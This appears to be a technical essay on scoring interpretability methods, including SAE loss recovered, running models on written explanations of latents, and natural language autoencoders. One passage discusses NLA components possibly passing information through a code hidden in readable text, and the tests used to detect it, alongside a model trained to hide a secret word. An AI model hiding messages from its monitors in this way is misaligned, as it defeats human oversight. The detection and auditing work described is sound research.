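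The calculation would take a modest amount of compute. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the latents on a token at once, so a team could sample firings in proportion to the absolute value of the estimated effect, as with the other weights, and rate each one on both its input and its output. To check the gradient estimates, the team could ablate every active latent on 1,000 tokens, one at a time, which takes about 50,000 runs at an L0 of 50.

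The error term needs a place in the total as well. Its estimated effect is $-\nabla_x m \cdot \varepsilon$, by the same linear approximation. With $e_i$ for the average absolute effect of latent $i$ and $e_\varepsilon$ for that of the error term, the interpretable share of all the measured effect is

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i s_i}{\sum_i e_i + e_\varepsilon}$$

If the latents' effects summed to 0.8, the error term's effect were 0.4 and the effect-weighted score were 70%, the interpretable share would be 47%. This share is somewhat too high because we take the absolute value of each latent's effect separately but treat the error as a single item, so opposing effects within the error cancel before we take its absolute value.

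## How well does the model run on the dictionary, or on its explanations, alone?

Latents overlap and interact, so their individual scores do not add up to what the dictionary does as a whole. Replacement tests avoid this problem by swapping the model's real activations for a substitute, running the rest of the model on it, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. The substitute can be the dictionary's reconstruction, or a reconstruction from latent activations that another model has predicted using only the written explanations.

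### Loss recovered

The test needs three measurements of the model's average prediction loss: $L_M$ with the real activations, $L_D$ with the dictionary's reconstruction in their place, and $L_0$ with the component removed, usually by setting its output to zero. Loss recovered compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from removal:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_D - L_M}{L_0 - L_M} = \frac{L_0 - L_D}{L_0 - L_M}$$

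The loss recovered is 1 if the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, 0 if it predicts no better than with the activations set to zero, and negative if it predicts worse than that.

Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss in their one-layer model with the dictionary of 4,096 latents, so running the model on the reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the MLP did. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

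They advised readers to treat these numbers with great caution, mainly because they expected a long tail, in which each further gain requires more latents as a dictionary gets closer to 100%. Here, 32 times as many latents cut the unrecovered part from 21% to 5.5%. If every 32-fold increase cut it by the same factor, reaching 1% would take roughly 11 million latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Two points can't establish a trend, and the weaker penalty probably caused part of the reduction, so adding latents alone might recover less.

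### A lenient baseline

Loss recovered depends heavily on how much deleting the component raises the loss. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, deleting one MLP raises it to 2.2, and zeroing the whole residual stream at some layer raises it to 10. A reconstruction that adds 0.15 to the loss would recover 25% if it replaced the MLP's output and 98% if it replaced the residual stream. The residual stream carries nearly everything the model has computed about the text, so zeroing it does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

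Researchers at OpenAI raised this objection and proposed a different yardstick. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, ask how much training compute it would take to produce a language model with the same loss. If $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$, and the original model used $C_M$, the compute-equivalent score is

$$\frac{C'}{C_M} \quad\text{where}\quad L(C') = L_D$$

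The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Running GPT-4 on the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against zeroing the activations, but the resulting loss was equivalent to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures describe the same reconstruction. They differ so much because loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.3, a reconstruction that added 0.15 to the loss would score 32%, and one that added 0.3 would score 10%.

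The compute-equivalent score requires similar models trained with less compute, which few teams have for a large model. Checkpoints saved during training can be used instead, with no extra training. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares the small model Pythia 160M with its earlier checkpoints. Replacing a single MLP with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction raised it to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10%. These percentages are rough because the checkpoints' losses on the test prompts did not fall steadily during training.

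### Credit for latents nobody understands

Both measures count latents in full even if nobody understands them. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one active latent per token could reconstruct the activations perfectly, by having a latent for every possible activation vector, and so recover all the loss while explaining nothing. They also say that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, although the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. The replacement score for attribution graphs also counts latents in full whether or not anyone understands them.

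A more informative test would keep only the latents that people can interpret. Let $I$ be the set of interpretable latents, and replace the activation with

$$\hat{x}_I = b + \sum_{i \in I} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{i \notin I} \bar{f}_i\,d_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is a latent's average activation. Averages are fairer than zeros, because removing a dense latent's constant offset would push the activation somewhere the model never goes.

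A team should also run the reverse test, keeping only the uninterpretable latents. Suppose the full dictionary recovers 90% of the loss, the interpretable latents alone recover 50%, and the rest alone recover 60%. The two contributions overlap, since 50 and 60 add up to more than 90. The interpretable latents account for 50 points if added first and 30 if added last, and a team could reasonably report that range.

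The published tests come close to measuring a model's loss when it runs only on the latents people understand, but none does exactly that. Munigety kept only the fifteen name latents in GPT-2 small, but measured variance explained instead of loss. Marks and colleagues ran Pythia-70M on circuits of influential nodes and measured the effect on a task, but chose the nodes by their effect, not by whether anyone understood them. Neither used ordinary text, which would require ratings for enough of the dictionary to decide which latents to keep.

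Even that test would overstate how well the explanations work, because it would use the real activations of every latent it kept, including weak firings that the explanations do not fit. To avoid this, we have to predict the activations from the explanations.

### Running the model on explanations

Bricken and colleagues suggested this in 2023. For 100,000 latents and one text of 4,096 tokens, a language model would have to make about 410 million predictions, which they estimated would cost roughly $12,500 to $25,000. A proper evaluation would need many such texts.

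Gao and colleagues made the test practical by explaining each latent with short token patterns, which are much simpler than English sentences. The method starts with a passage on which the latent fires and finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then puts a wildcard in place of any token in that ending that can change without stopping the latent from firing. For a latent that fires at the end of "can't stop", the pattern might be those two words, possibly with a wildcard in place of the first.

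When a pattern matched, they predicted that the latent fired. They multiplied the predicted strength $s$ by $\mathbb{E}[sa]/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, the factor that minimises squared error against the true strength $a$. If a pattern matches twice as often as its latent fires, this factor halves the prediction, which limits the harm from bad explanations.

They ran GPT-2 small with every latent in the layer 8 dictionary replaced by these predicted activations. At best, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better, but most of what the SAE reconstructed remained unexplained. The token patterns do not yet explain the layer well. English explanations might do better, because token patterns cannot describe topics or tone.

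The test also automatically gives more weight to latents that fire often, because an explanation that misses their firings raises the loss more. Gao and colleagues count this as an advantage, along with the fact that the test penalises both missed and false firings.

### The English version

Paulo and Belrose tried English explanations on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token, on 8 billion tokens. The transcoder had a linear shortcut from input to output, which improved its approximation of the MLP without lowering interpretability scores. A language model then explained each latent in one sentence.

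The experiment replaced the transcoder's encoder with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each latent and each prompt, Llama read the explanation and the text and rated how strongly the latent should fire on the last token, from 0 to 9. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gave each one. Over 10,000 prompts this took about 327 million predictions, not far below the number in the 2023 estimate, so most of the savings presumably came from using a small predictor.

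Llama's ratings were far too high overall, so they were corrected by quantile normalisation, which replaces each of a latent's predictions with the true activation of the same rank. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions remain above zero, and the highest of them takes the latent's highest true value. Paulo and Belrose took the true distribution from 10 million tokens and the predicted one from the 10,000 prompts. They then kept the 32 largest predictions on each token, decoded them, and ran the rest of Pythia on the result.

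With every latent replaced, Pythia's loss rose to that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the output to zero gave a statistically similar loss, so a predictor that ignored the explanations and always predicted "inactive" would have done almost as well. Without quantile normalisation, the model performed like one that had barely been trained. The same procedure on the residual stream, with an SAE instead of a transcoder, gave similar results on 1,000 prompts.

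The team also replaced only some of the latents and kept the real activations of the others. Replacing the latents with the best detection scores increased loss less than replacing random ones, which did worse than zeroing. This is some evidence that detection scores measure something useful. But the best-scoring latents may also fire less often, as the DeepMind results on frequency would suggest, in which case replacing them would do less damage even if their explanations were just as bad. Separating the two effects would require comparing sets of latents that account for the same share of firings.

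There was also little room for the explanations to show an effect. Running on the transcoder with its real activations was equivalent to 25% of the training data, and zeroing was equivalent to about 10–15%, so any set of explanations, however good, would have landed in or near this range. A layer whose removal did more damage would make a more sensitive test.

### Why 99% is not enough

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, the share of silent latents that the predictor marks as silent. Only 32 of the 32,768 latents are active on any token, so even a predictor with 99% specificity would produce more than 320 false firings, ten times the number of true ones. They observed a specificity of around 80%, which corresponds to about 6,500 false firings per token.

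Keeping only the 32 largest predictions doesn't solve the problem. At 99% specificity, even if the predictor identified all 32 true firings, it would also predict over 320 false ones. If it scored them all equally, only about 3 of the 32 it kept would be right.

Quantile normalisation reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose a latent fires on 10 of 10,000 prompts, and a predictor flags those 10 and 100 others with equal confidence. Normalisation keeps 10 of the 110, and about one of those is a true firing. Specificity rises from 99% to 99.9%, but sensitivity, the share of true firings that the predictor catches, falls from 100% to 9%.

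The two kinds of error also weight latents differently. With $p_i$ for firing frequency, $c_i$ for specificity and $r_i$ for sensitivity, the expected numbers of errors per token are

$$\text{missed firings} = \sum_i p_i\,(1 - r_i) \qquad\qquad \text{false firings} = \sum_i (1 - p_i)(1 - c_i) \approx \sum_i (1 - c_i)$$

At a given error rate, latents that fire more often have proportionally more missed firings, but nearly all latents have about the same number of false firings, because almost every latent is silent on almost every token. A frequency-weighted score would therefore give little weight to most false firings, which come mainly from the many rare latents. A uniform score weights false firings better, but the usual tests aren't precise enough for this to help. On a detection test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts, improving specificity from 99% to 99.9% raises the expected accuracy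 by less than half a point, while it cuts the false firings on Pythia's transcoder from over 320 to about 33 per token. To keep false firings from outnumbering true ones, the explanations would have to average about 99.9% specificity.

One variant of the experiment did beat zeroing. It took the true distribution for quantile normalisation from the 10,000 test prompts instead of the larger sample of 10 million tokens, and the loss improved significantly. However, this gives the predictor information that the explanations don't contain, namely exactly how many times each latent fires in the test and how strongly, though not on which tokens. Paulo and Belrose expected that predictions on 100,000 prompts would make the two distributions agree and beat zeroing legitimately, but they didn't have the resources to check.

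In this experiment, explanations of ordinary quality, which produce respectable detection scores, were too imprecise to run even one layer. The latents may still be interpretable, because the test covered only one sentence per latent, read by an 8-billion-parameter model, for a single layer of a small network. Longer explanations, or explanations written by contrasting a latent with its nearest neighbours as Paulo and Belrose suggest, might be specific enough.

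### Explaining activations without a dictionary

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have no latents, so they avoid the problem of predicting thousands of them. The method was developed at Anthropic and is described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces an activation vector. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained to make the second vector match the first. NLAs are scored by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as SAEs are, except that every activation is first scaled to length 1.

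This objective does not require the text to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without this step, the text in some runs became garbled even as the FVE rose. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for accurate reconstructions, then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

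The verbaliser and reconstructor could still communicate through a code hidden in readable text. To look for one, the team shuffled the points in the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but compression also removes information.

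Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training. For one text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a specific source that did not appear in the text. General claims about the theme were true more often than specific details. When the team deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the trend was noisy. Removing false claims related to the text also did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. This makes sense, since the reconstructor can still use the name of a wrong Korean chronicle as evidence that the text is about Korean history.

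A more direct test suggests that the FVE hardly depends on whether the claims are plausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that started training with a tendency to make implausible claims and ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. The paper also cites earlier work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at identifying what the activations contained. A description can evidently be distinctive enough to identify an activation without describing it well.

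*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes two stricter checks. The first is to score the explanations with a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbaliser, so the two can't have developed a shared code. The second is to judge each claim separately, in artificial scenarios where the true content of every activation is known.

### Does a better reconstruction mean a better explanation?

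Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored them repeatedly during training on tasks that resemble auditing a model. Every score improved greatly over the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the scores diverged. The explanations became better at revealing a secret word that the model had been trained to hide. They became worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem and at indicating the period in which a passage was written. They stayed about as good at indicating whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

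Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may not contain the information, that the verbaliser may not have learned to report it, or that the information may be of so little use for reconstruction that training replaces it with something more useful. They favour the last explanation for the two scores that fell.

False claims were easier to reduce than their flat rate in the original study might suggest. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. But when they applied the same supervision throughout training, the explanations became vaguer and more hedged, which also makes false claims less likely.

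As a baseline, they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. FVE compares a reconstruction with always guessing the average activation, which is a lenient baseline, like zeroing the residual stream. The 12-position NLA explains 0.16 of the 0.36 that the text baseline leaves unexplained, or about 44%.

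### What an NLA score leaves out

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English. An NLA has no latents to weight, so there is no need to choose between uniform, frequency and effect weighting. Each activation gets one explanation, and the FVE measures how much of the activation the whole explanation conveys. Anything the explanation leaves out lowers the FVE, whereas a weighted interpretability score for a dictionary has to include the error term separately.

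The FVE doesn't measure interpretability. For a dictionary, the interpretable share of the variance is the FVE multiplied by the variance-weighted score. For an NLA we have only the FVE, and readable text doesn't guarantee that the score is 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructor, a large language model trained for the purpose, can recover 70% of the variance from the text. A person who reads the same text may understand less than 70% of the activation.

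Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recorded whether each claim in an explanation was true and how much the reconstruction error rose without it. That rise could serve as a weight, giving a rough version of the missing factor. If deleting three claims raised the error by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and only the first claim were true, the weighted accuracy would be 60%, compared with 33% if each claim counted equally. As with ablated latents, redundant claims would each look unimportant. The measure would also cover only claims about the input text, because claims about what the model is thinking, which auditors care about most, have no text to check them against.

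A team explains each latent in a dictionary once and can reuse the explanation on any text, while an NLA has to write a new description for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find describing every activation impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

The loss-recovered test could also be run on an NLA's reconstructions, by replacing the real activations with them and measuring how well the model predicts text. The closest the team came was an experiment on a single poem, in which Claude had planned to end a line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed the activation from the edited text, and substituted it for the original at the end of the previous line. The rhyme did not change in Claude Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the line consistently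 ended in "mouse".
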